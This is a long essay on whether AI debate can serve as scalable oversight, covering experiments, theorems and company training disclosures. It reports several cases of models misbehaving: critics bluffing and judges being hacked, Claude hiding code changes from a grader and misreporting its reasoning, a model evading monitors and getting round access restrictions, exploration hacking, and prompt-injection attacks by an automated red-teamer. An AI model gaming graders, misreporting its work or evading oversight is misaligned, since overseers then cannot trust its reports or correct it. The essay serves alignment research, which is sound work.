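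But a word limit is a crude solution, because some flaws take more than 150 words to explain, and those may matter most in superhuman work. One alternative is to stop rewarding persuasion. In *RLAC* (2025), a method for training models on free-form writing tasks, the critic names a specific requirement that the text may violate, and an external validator checks whether it does. The result is used to train both the critic and the model that wrote the text. Using capital letters doesn't help the critic if the validator is reliable. But the method needs a validator that can settle each objection, and debate is meant to help when the judge struggles to settle them.

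### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. They compared RLAIF, two-turn debate, and a three-turn version in which the proposer answers the critique.

Three-turn debate kept the judge's verdicts accurate longest, followed by two-turn debate and then RLAIF. Three-turn debate with the handicapped judge produced a proposer almost as accurate as two-turn debate with the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the third turn had made no difference. This fits what Elasky and colleagues found, that rebuttals rarely changed the verdicts of judges who could already follow the problem. It also fits the prediction that debate helps more as the debaters' advantage over the judge grows, which is what we'd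 expect if companies haven't needed debate yet. But the team increased that advantage only once, and did so by handicapping the judge rather than strengthening the debaters.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. With the handicapped judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides, and the proposer's first answers improved. The 2018 proposal assumed that honest arguments would win because they are better. Here, a debater's dishonesty may have mattered less because its opponent was there to contradict it.

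In another test, the team instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes revealed the instruction in its solution. After enough training it ignored the instruction and became about as accurate as usual, under both debate and RLAIF. With the handicapped judge, the team also told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. The proposer still recovered, but the critic kept convincing the judge of errors it had invented. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned bad aims in training would be harder to correct than one merely told to misbehave.

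### Does the critic need training at all?

Debate differs from giving the grader a list of objections because it trains both players. Gould and others at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies scalable oversight, looked for a low-compute way to measure how much this training adds. They generated many texts and selected those that did best with the judge, instead of changing a model's weights.

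For each question, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the results. They then calculated which solution would come out on top if the proposer submitted the best of n attempts. If we rank N solutions by score, with 1 the lowest and N the highest, and draw n of them at random with replacement, the chance that the solution ranked r is the best one drawn is

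(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 1, each has a 2% chance. With n = 10, the top solution's chance rises to about 18%, while the 25th-ranked solution's chance falls to about 0.03%. A larger n acts like more training because it moves probability towards solutions the judge likes. The same method works for the critic, with the ranking reversed. Researchers can also increase the pressure on one player without changing the other, which is an advantage over a real training run.

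With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both players, the results depended on the task. On ten programming-contest problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval without a critic made them less accurate, even though the judge approved more of them. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. On proofs written in Lean, a critic reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the proposer write more before answering helped more than debate did.

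Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference to average accuracy on any of the three, compared with using an ordinary critic that was prompted to attack the solution but not optimised to win. Results on individual programming problems suggest why. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten, where the best critiques included an input that made the program fail. On a problem where no critique found such an input, optimisation made things worse.

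In a follow-up comment on the post, one researcher reported that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Using only the critique that most damaged the solution added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's score, which doesn't require training a critic.

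If this holds for real training, it supports the explanation that debate is missing because an easier method competes with it. A company could get most of the benefit by prompting an existing model to criticise each solution, without training two players against each other. It would first need to check that the critic recognises errors better than the judge does, as *When does debate help a weak judge* recommends.

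There is some evidence against this. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, debate with a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF, and conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. In a long training run, the proposer can discover what a fixed critic misses and exploit it on every problem, as DeepMind's proposer learned to impersonate the judge. Selecting from 50 solutions can't produce a trick that appears in none of them, or build one up gradually across problems. Arcadia Alignment lists this among the limitations, along with the small number of questions (28 in the main experiments) and debaters that couldn't reason privately before writing. The method also had trouble detecting small effects, because the estimates get noisier as the selection gets stricter.

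So the null result is good evidence that a trained critic isn't needed when the pressure on the proposer is light, but weak evidence about large training runs, which last thousands of steps. To settle the question, someone would have to train one proposer against a frozen critic and another against a critic that is still learning, with the same computing budget, until at least one proposer started to hack the judge.

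### What debate training costs

Debate took longer than RLAIF to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable. Only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and the rest trained it as the critic. If progress were proportional to the learning rate and to the share of the batch spent on solving problems, the model would learn to solve them about 8 times more slowly per step (4 × 2). This estimate is crude because learning isn't exactly proportional to either, and practice as the critic might also help the model solve problems.

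It might also get in the way, since one set of weights has to learn both jobs. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory. Either way, the critic has to write objections, the judge has to read them, and the training software becomes more complicated. Small experiments are still affordable. Wells and colleagues estimated that a 100-step run would cost about $250. But for a company training a frontier model, even a twofold slowdown would be expensive, and an eightfold one would be within the range that Irving expects companies to accept only during a coordinated pause.

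Whether that is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. Kenton and colleagues tried two that need no critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. The proposer learned to hack this judge even faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and didn't stop the hacking.

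Penalties that constrain training are a stronger rival to debate than either of these. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to fool a small AI judge of school mathematics by adding stray brackets and HTML tags. A standard penalty for drifting from the starting model largely prevented this. So did gradient regularisation, which penalises large training gradients and also gave better final accuracy. A weaker judge with gradient regularisation did as well as a stronger judge without it. The maths judge could see the correct answer, though, so its job was far easier than that of DeepMind's judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than such constraints to keep working as models improve, because the critic improves along with the proposer. That's plausible, but they haven't compared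 the two.

### Training without an answer key

DeepMind's team needed several attempts to balance the game, and could tell from the answer key which ones had worked. A company training on a fuzzy task would have to choose the word limit, the number of turns and the learning rate without an answer key. Some failures would still be obvious, such as a critic that wins every time, but a critic that wins half the time with a mixture of real flaws and bluffs would be much harder to diagnose.

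In one respect, though, mathematics was a harder test than it looks, because the judge had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number, so even after a critic exposes a faulty step, the judge may have to work out the answer itself. In a research report, a serious flaw in the reasoning would usually justify rejecting the conclusion, so debate might help more there if the judge can tell a serious flaw from a minor one.

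For fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models by debate and using a much stronger model, which takes no part in the training, to rate the work in place of an answer key. If the strong model's ratings rise along with the weak judge's, the training is probably working. If the two diverge, the proposer is probably hacking the judge. Both models might rate the same bad arguments highly, so people would have to check a sample of the strong model's ratings on work they can still assess.

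## Does theory say debate would work on superhuman tasks?

The prematurity view is right only if debate will work when companies need it, on tasks with no answer key and with debaters far more capable than their judge. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so the most direct evidence is mathematical. Since 2018, researchers have proved several theorems showing that the honest debater wins if the debaters and the judge meet certain conditions. These conditions have become more realistic, but it isn't clear that real models and judges meet them.

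### Checking one step out of a trillion

The 2018 proposal included a proof that, with optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge does work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, which is the usual standard for a feasible amount. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, however long it takes. The hardest of them probably take far too long for any judge to solve alone.

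Debate gets around this because the debaters can keep cutting a long computation in half. For example, a short computation might start with 3 and, at each step, double the number and keep only the last two digits. After eight steps the result is 68, but Alice falsely claims that it is 64, and Bob disputes this.

1. Alice has to give the number after step 4. She says 48, which is correct, so Bob disputes the second half.
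2. She gives the number after step 6 as 92. That is correct too, so Bob disputes steps 7 and 8.
3. She has to give the number after step 7. The truth is 84, but doubling 84 leads to 68, so she says 82, which leads to 64. Bob disputes step 7.
4. The judge doubles 92, gets 184, keeps the 84 and rules against Alice.

She would have lost even if she had lied earlier. If her claim about a stretch of the computation is false, her claim about at least one half of it is also false, whatever midpoint she names, and Bob picks that half. She can defend a true claim by naming true midpoints, which leaves Bob no false half to pick. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so 40 rounds are enough to reduce a computation of 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion) to a single step, the only one the judge checks. But the judge has to read what is in the computer's memory at each midpoint, which is why the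 theorem limits memory but not time.

UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) notes that if the debaters can also cross-examine each other, optimal debate covers an even larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

These results depend on very strong assumptions. Both debaters must play perfectly, which for the hardest problems in PSPACE would probably take more computing power than any real machine has. Bob must always know which half is false, the judge must never get the last step wrong, and the question must be one that can be broken into steps.

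Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question whether computing power is the right way to model an AI's advantage over people. They think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of very hard problems. When an AI seems to solve them, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. If so, a superhuman debater may know that an answer is right without having a chain of steps to show the judge.

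### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The assumption that Bob can find the false part turned out to be the weak point, and experiments with human debaters showed this before any theorist did. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, ran debates between people about physics problems. The judge hadn't seen the background to the problem and didn't know the answer. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Barnes kept finding ways for the dishonest side to win and changing the rules to stop them, until she found one she couldn't fix.

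The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could locate. The honest debater might say that the argument was muddled and must be wrong somewhere. The dishonest debater could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. The exchange looked to the judge like a plausible argument with no counterargument.

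Ordinary trickery is easier to deal with than an obfuscated argument, which even an equally clever opponent can't counter. Irving's example of ordinary trickery is Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted state bills with clauses that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills, but an opponent as clever as Moses could have read the bills and pointed them out.

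For example, let N be a 1,000-digit number that is the product of two secret primes of about 500 digits each. Alice falsely claims that N is prime. She argues that N has no divisor between 2 and its square root, then splits that range into 1,000 intervals and claims that each contains no divisor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Bob knows from a quick test that N isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and no publicly known method can find them in practice. He has to guess which interval contains a divisor. He guesses wrong 99.9% of the time, and Alice then wins because the claim she is defending is true.

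Bob has a way out here, since he could teach the judge the quick test. On many questions there may be no such shortcut.

Obfuscated arguments can arise whenever people rely on a model to explain the reasons for an answer, not just in debate, because a model may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, even when that evidence is decisive. Irving thinks that Constitutional AI and amplification (in which a supervisor gets help from copies of a model on parts of a question) have "a pretty good shot" at running into the problem too, if developers use them beyond the point where people can supervise reliably. So obfuscated arguments are a reason to doubt debate, but not to expect its rivals to do better on the same tasks.

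### Weaker assumptions, narrower guarantees

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate in 2024. They proved that honesty can win when both debaters have limited computing power, but for a more limited class of problems. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, this protocol can work with a single human judgement, but the time it takes grows with the whole tree of possible sub-claims. If each claim splits into 99 parts for three levels, the tree ends in 99³ = 970,299 claims. That is manageable if the debaters could work through the tree anyway, as in the doubling example. The protocol doesn't help when the tree is too large for anyone to search, which is when a flaw is easiest to hide.

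The same three researchers tackled obfuscated arguments in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks the sub-claim where she thinks Bob's probability is furthest off, and they repeat the process on that one.
4. When they reach something simple enough, the judge settles it. Alice gains if Bob's probabilities turn out to be wrong.

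In the example with N, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. That is right on average, so Alice can't expect to gain by picking any particular interval. His probabilities also don't support her conclusion, because even if the claims were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bob therefore no longer needs to know where the flaw is to keep Alice from winning.

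But an honest Alice who defends a real prime in the same way is treated the same way, since Bob can't tell the difference. The guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. UK AISI points out that on unstable questions the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but not useful.

In forum comments, Irving lists other conditions: a technical one called compactness, and A-provability, which means that Alice knows how to answer the sub-claims correctly. Without A-provability, he explains, one could rewrite almost any problem algebraically so that it had plenty of independent evidence and looked stable, but this wouldn't help if Alice couldn't work out what the evidence was.

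The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. And it is a Stackelberg guarantee, which means that Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy Alice commits to. But his reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way, so in training he might have to find a new one each time she changes her strategy.

### Making Alice argue robustly

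*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) removes both weaknesses. Its protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but instead of estimating anything, Bob checks whether Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few of its parts. If it does, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random and the debate continues there.

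In their example, an AI agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If Alice says that this is true of two thirds of the papers, and her conclusion is false, then she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the ones she counted in her favour, so if Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake, even if he doesn't know where the mistakes are. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and he might have to check all 50 to find it.

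The measure behind this is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Call a set B of sub-claims critical if reversing Alice's answers on all of them would change her conclusion. If Bob picks sub-claim i with probability pᵢ, then

1/ρ = the maximum, over Bob's choices of p, of the minimum, over critical sets B, of Σ pᵢ for i in B

In words, 1/ρ is the best chance of hitting a false part that Bob can guarantee himself when the conclusion is false. For an argument with 99 parts, the numbers come out like this:

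| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance of hitting a false part |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 parts must be true | 99 | 1% |
| Majority vote, 50 in favour | 50 | 2% |
| Majority vote, 66 in favour | 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority vote, 80 in favour | 2.6 | 39% |

Li and his co-authors prove that if the debate goes d levels deep and the rules cap ρ at each level, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. Running the debate 293 times would catch a false claim with 99% probability, and 293 is far fewer than the 970,299 endpoints of the full tree. An honest Alice always wins if her claim has a robust breakdown and she can find it and answer its parts. These results hold for every question, and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Training should find such a strategy more easily than one that depends on the opponent.

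For training, though, 1 in 64 could be a weak signal. An honest proposer would win every time and a dishonest one might win 63 debates out of 64, so it could take a lot of training to detect the difference. This is the worst case, in which Bob has no idea where the flaw is. A critic that recognises some flaws would do better.

The October paper also proves that any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions if it can use the human judge only by asking questions and reading the answers. This is discouraging, since in Alice's argument about N, ρ is 1,000 at the first level alone. Getting past this limit would take something like access to how the judge reaches a verdict. That kind of access makes much stronger protocols possible for computer programs, but Li and his co-authors doubt that it would work for people, because someone would have to "read the code" behind human judgement.

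How much this rules out depends on the task. In a mathematical proof, every step has to be right, so ρ is as large as the number of steps, but a proof checker can check those. The claim that one player has a won position in Go is also very sensitive, because it has to hold against every possible reply. Many fuzzy questions are less sensitive, because the evidence for an answer accumulates and no single item decides it. Li and his co-authors argue that people should be suspicious anyway of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. This helps debate, since the theory works best on roughly the kind of task that has no automatic check. The match isn't exact, because a single bug can invalidate a research report, however much other evidence the report contains.

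The theorems also assume that a true answer to every part gives a true answer to the whole. Everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining the parts, such as believing whatever most correct papers support. If the papers all overlook the same thing, the rule may be wrong, and sampling more of them won't reveal the error. The theorems also treat the judge's answers at the bottom of the tree as true by definition, so if people reliably believe some falsehood, Alice can use it and still count as honest under the proof.

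### Can the debaters learn to play this way?

A theorem about the best strategy doesn't show that training will find it. Lechner and colleagues criticize most earlier theory for assuming that both players know how the judge decides and only have to play well. In training, the debaters have to infer from the verdicts what the judge accepts, and nobody tells them the right answer.

Lechner and colleagues model debate as a long series of questions. On each one, the proposer gives an answer, the debaters argue and the judge returns a verdict. They measure success by how many wrong answers the proposer gives in total, not by how many debates it wins. They prove that for some problems, debaters who argue against each other never learn, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. One plausible reason is that an opponent trying to win the current debate picks the argument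 most likely to succeed, which may reveal nothing about how the judge decides, while a cooperative partner can raise the most informative objection.

Their result about judges' errors is more worrying. On some problems where debaters would make only d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause at least d × k mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. If d is 10 and the judge gets 100 of 10,000 verdicts wrong, the proposer could give about 1,000 wrong answers, so a 1% error rate in judging becomes a 10% error rate in answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each question, 100 wrong labels would cause around 142 mistakes on a comparable problem, again ignoring constants.

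Both results show that such problems exist, not that they are typical, and both assume that the debaters start out knowing only a list of possible judges. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people find convincing, so it starts with a much better idea of its judge. Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment is also evidence that adversarial debaters can learn something useful from an imperfect judge. However, the theory does undermine the idea that a judge who is nearly always right must be good enough.

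Guan and Hou had a more basic problem when they tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, in a paper for a 2026 AAAI symposium. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts, and had a stronger model settle the claims at the bottom of the tree. They trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, (p − y)², where p is its probability and y is 1 for a true sub-claim and 0 for a false one. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25. They then compared what the theory assumes with what happened:

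| Assumption | Result in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Its score fluctuated, with no consistent improvement |
| The parts of an argument support the whole and are stable | Sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
| Each player learns a good reply to the other | The prover hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero |
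| The judge settles the final claims reliably | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level, even though it could read the text. Too little training may partly explain this. Guan and Hou updated the prover only once every five rounds of training, or about 20 times in a run of 100 rounds. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days.

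They also kept the trees shallow and never tested whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments, so the experiment is weak evidence against the theorems. It is better evidence of how much has to work before the theorems become relevant. The simpler game at Google DeepMind needed a word limit and some tuning. This one needs coherent sub-claims, sensible probabilities and reliable final verdicts all at once, and if any of them is missing, training the others provides little useful signal. Guan and Hou suggest getting the verdicts right first, then training the estimator alone, and only then letting the players compete. If debate is "not ready", one would expect this sort of engineering to be missing.

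### Debates that end after a few turns

All of these protocols need debaters who can follow an argument through many levels, but, as Irving said, models lose accuracy after a couple of turns.

Small error rates would be enough to cause this. If a debater handled each turn correctly 90% of the time, it would get through ten turns without a mistake only 35% of the time. At 99% per turn, it would get through ten turns 90% of the time, but a hundred only 37% of the time. (These are invented figures, and they assume that a debater never recovers from a mistake. Models that notice and correct their own errors would last much longer.)

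This limits how far today's experiments can support or undermine the theory. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals rarely changed a verdict, and Arnesen and colleagues found that a second round added nothing, but neither result is much evidence about debates in which the tenth exchange exposes a flaw that nobody could have reached in the second. Google DeepMind's two-turn debates, the main success, worked because a critic pointed out errors to a judge who could read the whole solution. They didn't test whether a judge can rely on a single branch of an argument that is too big to read, which is what the theorems are about.

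Obfuscated arguments haven't appeared in experiments with models, but for the same reason, that isn't reassuring. Irving thinks the scalable oversight experiments since the original work have been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem." Barnes found the problem in debates between people, who can sustain a complicated argument, and only after closing off the easier ways to cheat. A model that can win by writing in capital letters doesn't have to construct an obfuscated argument. Irving wants more debates with human participants, and datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

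### What a developer would still have to show

In 2025, UK AISI worked out what a complete argument would look like if a developer wanted to use debate to show that a model was safe. Their example is an agent that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a sealed datacentre, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer would have to defend four claims:

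1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers, except in a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small after deployment.
4. The mistakes that remain can't add up to a disaster.

The biggest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The rewards would level off and training would seem to have finished. UK AISI has several ideas for detecting this but no method it considers reliable. One idea is to freeze Alice, train Bob further and see whether her reward drops.

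The theorems address the second claim. They compare a debate with an imaginary process in which the debaters explore every possible argument and counterargument and a judge rules on every branch. If the theorems' conditions hold, a single debate gives nearly the same answer as the full process. A separate argument is needed to show that the full process would find the truth, and UK AISI sees several ways it might not. Some truths may be knowable only through intuitions built from many examples, which nobody can set out as a deductive argument. A dishonest debater could use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only the ends of branches wouldn't notice. Cross-examination would catch that trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. People also make systematic mistakes, which get rewarded every time instead of averaging out over a long training run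 as random errors should. UK AISI expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

To support the third claim, the developer would keep running debates on the agent's work and retraining it throughout deployment. The fourth claim depends on how much damage the agent could do through its errors. If it takes 1,000 actions per session and 1% are bad, it takes about 10 bad actions. That may be tolerable if sabotaging the research would take 50, but not if it would take one. UK AISI therefore restricts the argument to settings where single errors do little damage, and assumes the datacentre is reset between sessions so that errors can't build up. It also excludes questions about values. Even with these restrictions, UK AISI concludes that the argument is "not that strong with current techniques".

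A company that only wanted better rewards wouldn't need the last two claims, and would need only a much weaker version of the first two. The theory therefore matters most to the more ambitious case for debate, which is that it could let people trust models that nobody can check.

### Whether tuning could replace theory

Companies may not need theorems. RLHF became standard without one, and Irving concedes that decades of machine learning have taught developers that experiments work. He says that some versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, appeared superhuman when they played against themselves but then lost badly to a person, because self-play had gone wrong. The developers changed something and tried again until it worked.

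Irving expects this kind of tinkering to be less dependable for alignment. A company will notice if a training method produces a weak model, because the model won't be useful, but it may not notice if a method produces a capable model with bad aims. He imagines each kind of failure happening 20% of the time with superintelligent models. If the model is weak, the company loses a generation of models and fixes the problem, but if a capable model has bad aims, it takes over and nobody gets another try. If debate training had taught a model to persuade instead of to be right, a company might not find out by using it.

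Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, doubts that even much better research would be enough. He and Irving argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors," and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

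Yudkowsky objects to the whole enterprise, so a better debate protocol wouldn't answer his objection. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he has hope because very few people have worked on the theory, useful definitions may turn out to be fairly shallow, and models can now prove theorems quickly. He also hopes that developers don't have to hit their target exactly, because a model close enough to good behaviour might help correct its successors. If they do have to hit it exactly, he said, "we're not going to make it."

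## What did AI companies use instead, and did debate lose to it?

AI companies have kept improving their models without a theorem about supervision and, as far as is publicly known, without debate. They disclose little about what they used instead, so it is hard to tell whether debate lost to something better.

### What companies disclose about their rewards

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report that covers safety tests at length and training in a few paragraphs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, by refining their thinking, trying different strategies and recognising their mistakes, but it doesn't name the source of the reward. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 in much the same words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training that aims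 to align the model's behaviour with Claude's constitution, a document of principles that Anthropic wrote for it.

Anthropic pays crowd workers for "preference selection", which provides the data for RLHF. The final phase of training for Opus 5 used thousands of environments, and the episodes Anthropic quotes include a multiple-choice puzzle, a programming problem and a request to estimate how likely some code is to compile. Those all look like tasks a program can grade. Anthropic's (2026) summary of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, mentions an automated system that graded coding work during training. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in its training tasks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning".

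Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have sometimes been more specific. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes using rule-based checks for mathematics and code and, for more general requests, reward models trained on preferences. Moonshot's Kimi K2 also ranks its own answers against rubrics, and is trained on tasks with checkable answers to keep its grading accurate, according to the company's 2025 report. Neither company describes rewarding a critic for winning.

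This doesn't prove that nobody uses debate. OpenAI's phrase about grading could cover anything from a longer rubric to a critic trained to win arguments. To see how much silence leaves open, suppose that each of four leading companies had a 5% chance of using debate, and that a company using it would say so half the time. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that a silent company uses debate is then

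(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

and the chance that at least one of the four does is about 10%, if their choices are independent. For Google DeepMind the chance is probably lower. Kenton and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that, to their knowledge, they were the first to show that training all of a capable model's weights by debate beats training it without a critic. They would be unlikely to write that if debate were already part of training Gemini.

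### Methods that do parts of debate's job

Debate is supposed to provide a reward for tasks that have no answer key, expose flaws that the grader would miss, and keep doing so as the model improves. AI companies have other ways of doing some of this.

RLVR avoids the problem of a weak judge by not using one, and in mathematics it has worked well past human level. But it rewards only what the check covers. In one of the Opus 5 episodes, Claude privately guessed the answer to a puzzle about folding a cube because the problem looked familiar, then told the user that it had followed the diagonals across the faces. Anthropic doesn't describe the actual reward, but if there were four options and the reward depended only on the letter chosen, bluffing would earn 0.25 on average and an honest "I don't know" would earn nothing, so training would favour bluffing. A critic could point out that the explanation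 was empty, but this would help only if the judge were instructed to take the explanation into account.

Companies can also extend training to fuzzier tasks by collecting more data. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this takes a lot of work but no great leap in generalisation. Companies get some information about where customers find a model weak, then buy or generate examples of those kinds of tasks. He expects models to become good at turning records of people's work into training environments, which would speed this up. This work competes with debate for money and staff. The approach becomes much harder when nobody building the environment knows what a good result looks like.

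For tasks without an answer key, a model can grade the answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The rubric partly replaces a critic because it points the grader to what it should check. Kenton and colleagues think AI graders could become the dominant way to train models on such tasks, partly because developers don't have to design a separate reward function for each task.

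HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI uses for testing, illustrates a weakness of rubrics. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so OpenAI takes off points for length. On the version for clinicians, the formula is

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2, so it lost about 3.5 points and ended with 64.7. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers and lost about 5.4. This length correction applies to a test score, not a training reward, but developers could do the same in training. It resembles the word limit that Google DeepMind put on its critic. The correction works because a program can count characters, but there is no such formula for penalising an answer that is concise, well organised and wrong in a way the people who wrote the rubric didn't foresee.

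The model can also grade its own work, which provides a second look without training a second player. Irving explains that this might not work because the weaker model comes first and has to supervise the stronger one, so errors in its judgement can pass to its successor. A company that already had a perfectly aligned superintelligence wouldn't have this problem, because that system could supervise the training of all its predecessors, possibly with the algorithms companies use today.

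Another form of self-critique takes less compute and relies on the model to report its own misconduct. During some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. Anthropic later asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarise the work from records of such sessions, and it mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. Asking for these summaries could catch most cheating of this kind without an opponent. But Anthropic already knew that these sessions contained hidden changes, and a model that is rewarded for passing might eventually learn to leave them out of its summaries too.

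Written principles set out what counts as a good answer, as the judge's instructions do in a debate. According to Irving, Anthropic mostly explains the character it wants and adds a few hard rules, while OpenAI relies on many more rules. OpenAI's results suggest that its alignment training carries over to new situations. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI built a test in which a warning or an access restriction blocked a task. Astra looked for a way round the block in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

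In those tests, though, people could tell what the right behaviour was. A grader can't use a principle such as "be honest" to work out whether a particular research finding is true. The UK AI Security Institute names generalisation and scalable oversight as the leading candidates for training agents on tasks that are hard to supervise. Irving thinks companies rely too much on generalisation.

Companies also audit their models' behaviour after the fact. For Opus 5, Anthropic had another Claude model summarise about 1.5 million training episodes, then condense the summaries so people could look for suspicious patterns. Claude models read about 400 episodes in full, and a person checked the notable claims. Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to criticise a draft of the alignment assessment. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents, and Anthropic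 revised the draft in response to the review.

Debate was supposed to provide this kind of help, but with trained debaters instead of prompted models. Nobody rewarded Mythos 5 for winning, so it had little incentive to invent objections. It also wasn't trained against an author who was trying to hide something. Monitoring has a similar limit. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to.

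OpenAI does train against an opponent in one area. An automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to plant malicious instructions in material that the model reads, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23%. OpenAI can therefore do adversarial training, but this kind avoids debate's hardest problem, which is that the judge may not be able to tell which side is right. With GPT-Red, it is usually clear whether an attack worked.

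### What became of Anthropic's debate project

Anthropic tried debate before most of these methods were well developed. Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham wrote up its plan as a joint agenda with New York University. The plan differed from the 2018 proposal. Debaters could argue however they liked, and the judge would read the whole argument instead of a single branch. The judge would train alongside the debaters on questions with known answers. A debate could also end undecided if neither side made a complete case, so that a debater couldn't win just with an obfuscated argument.

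Bowman explained the thinking in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from around the end of 2023. An audience member suggested copying peer review, where nobody has to argue for a claim they don't believe. Bowman replied that developers can't assume a model will sincerely pick the side its evidence supports. That makes the situation more like a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect and courts use adversarial argument.

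Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 update for Anthropic covered a small part of this plan. Its aim was to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. Training used 1,586 questions, and the most heavily trained debater had only 50 steps of reinforcement learning. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing the arguments, stayed at about 67% accuracy. The advantage of reading the arguments grew from 5.9 to 10.7 points during training.

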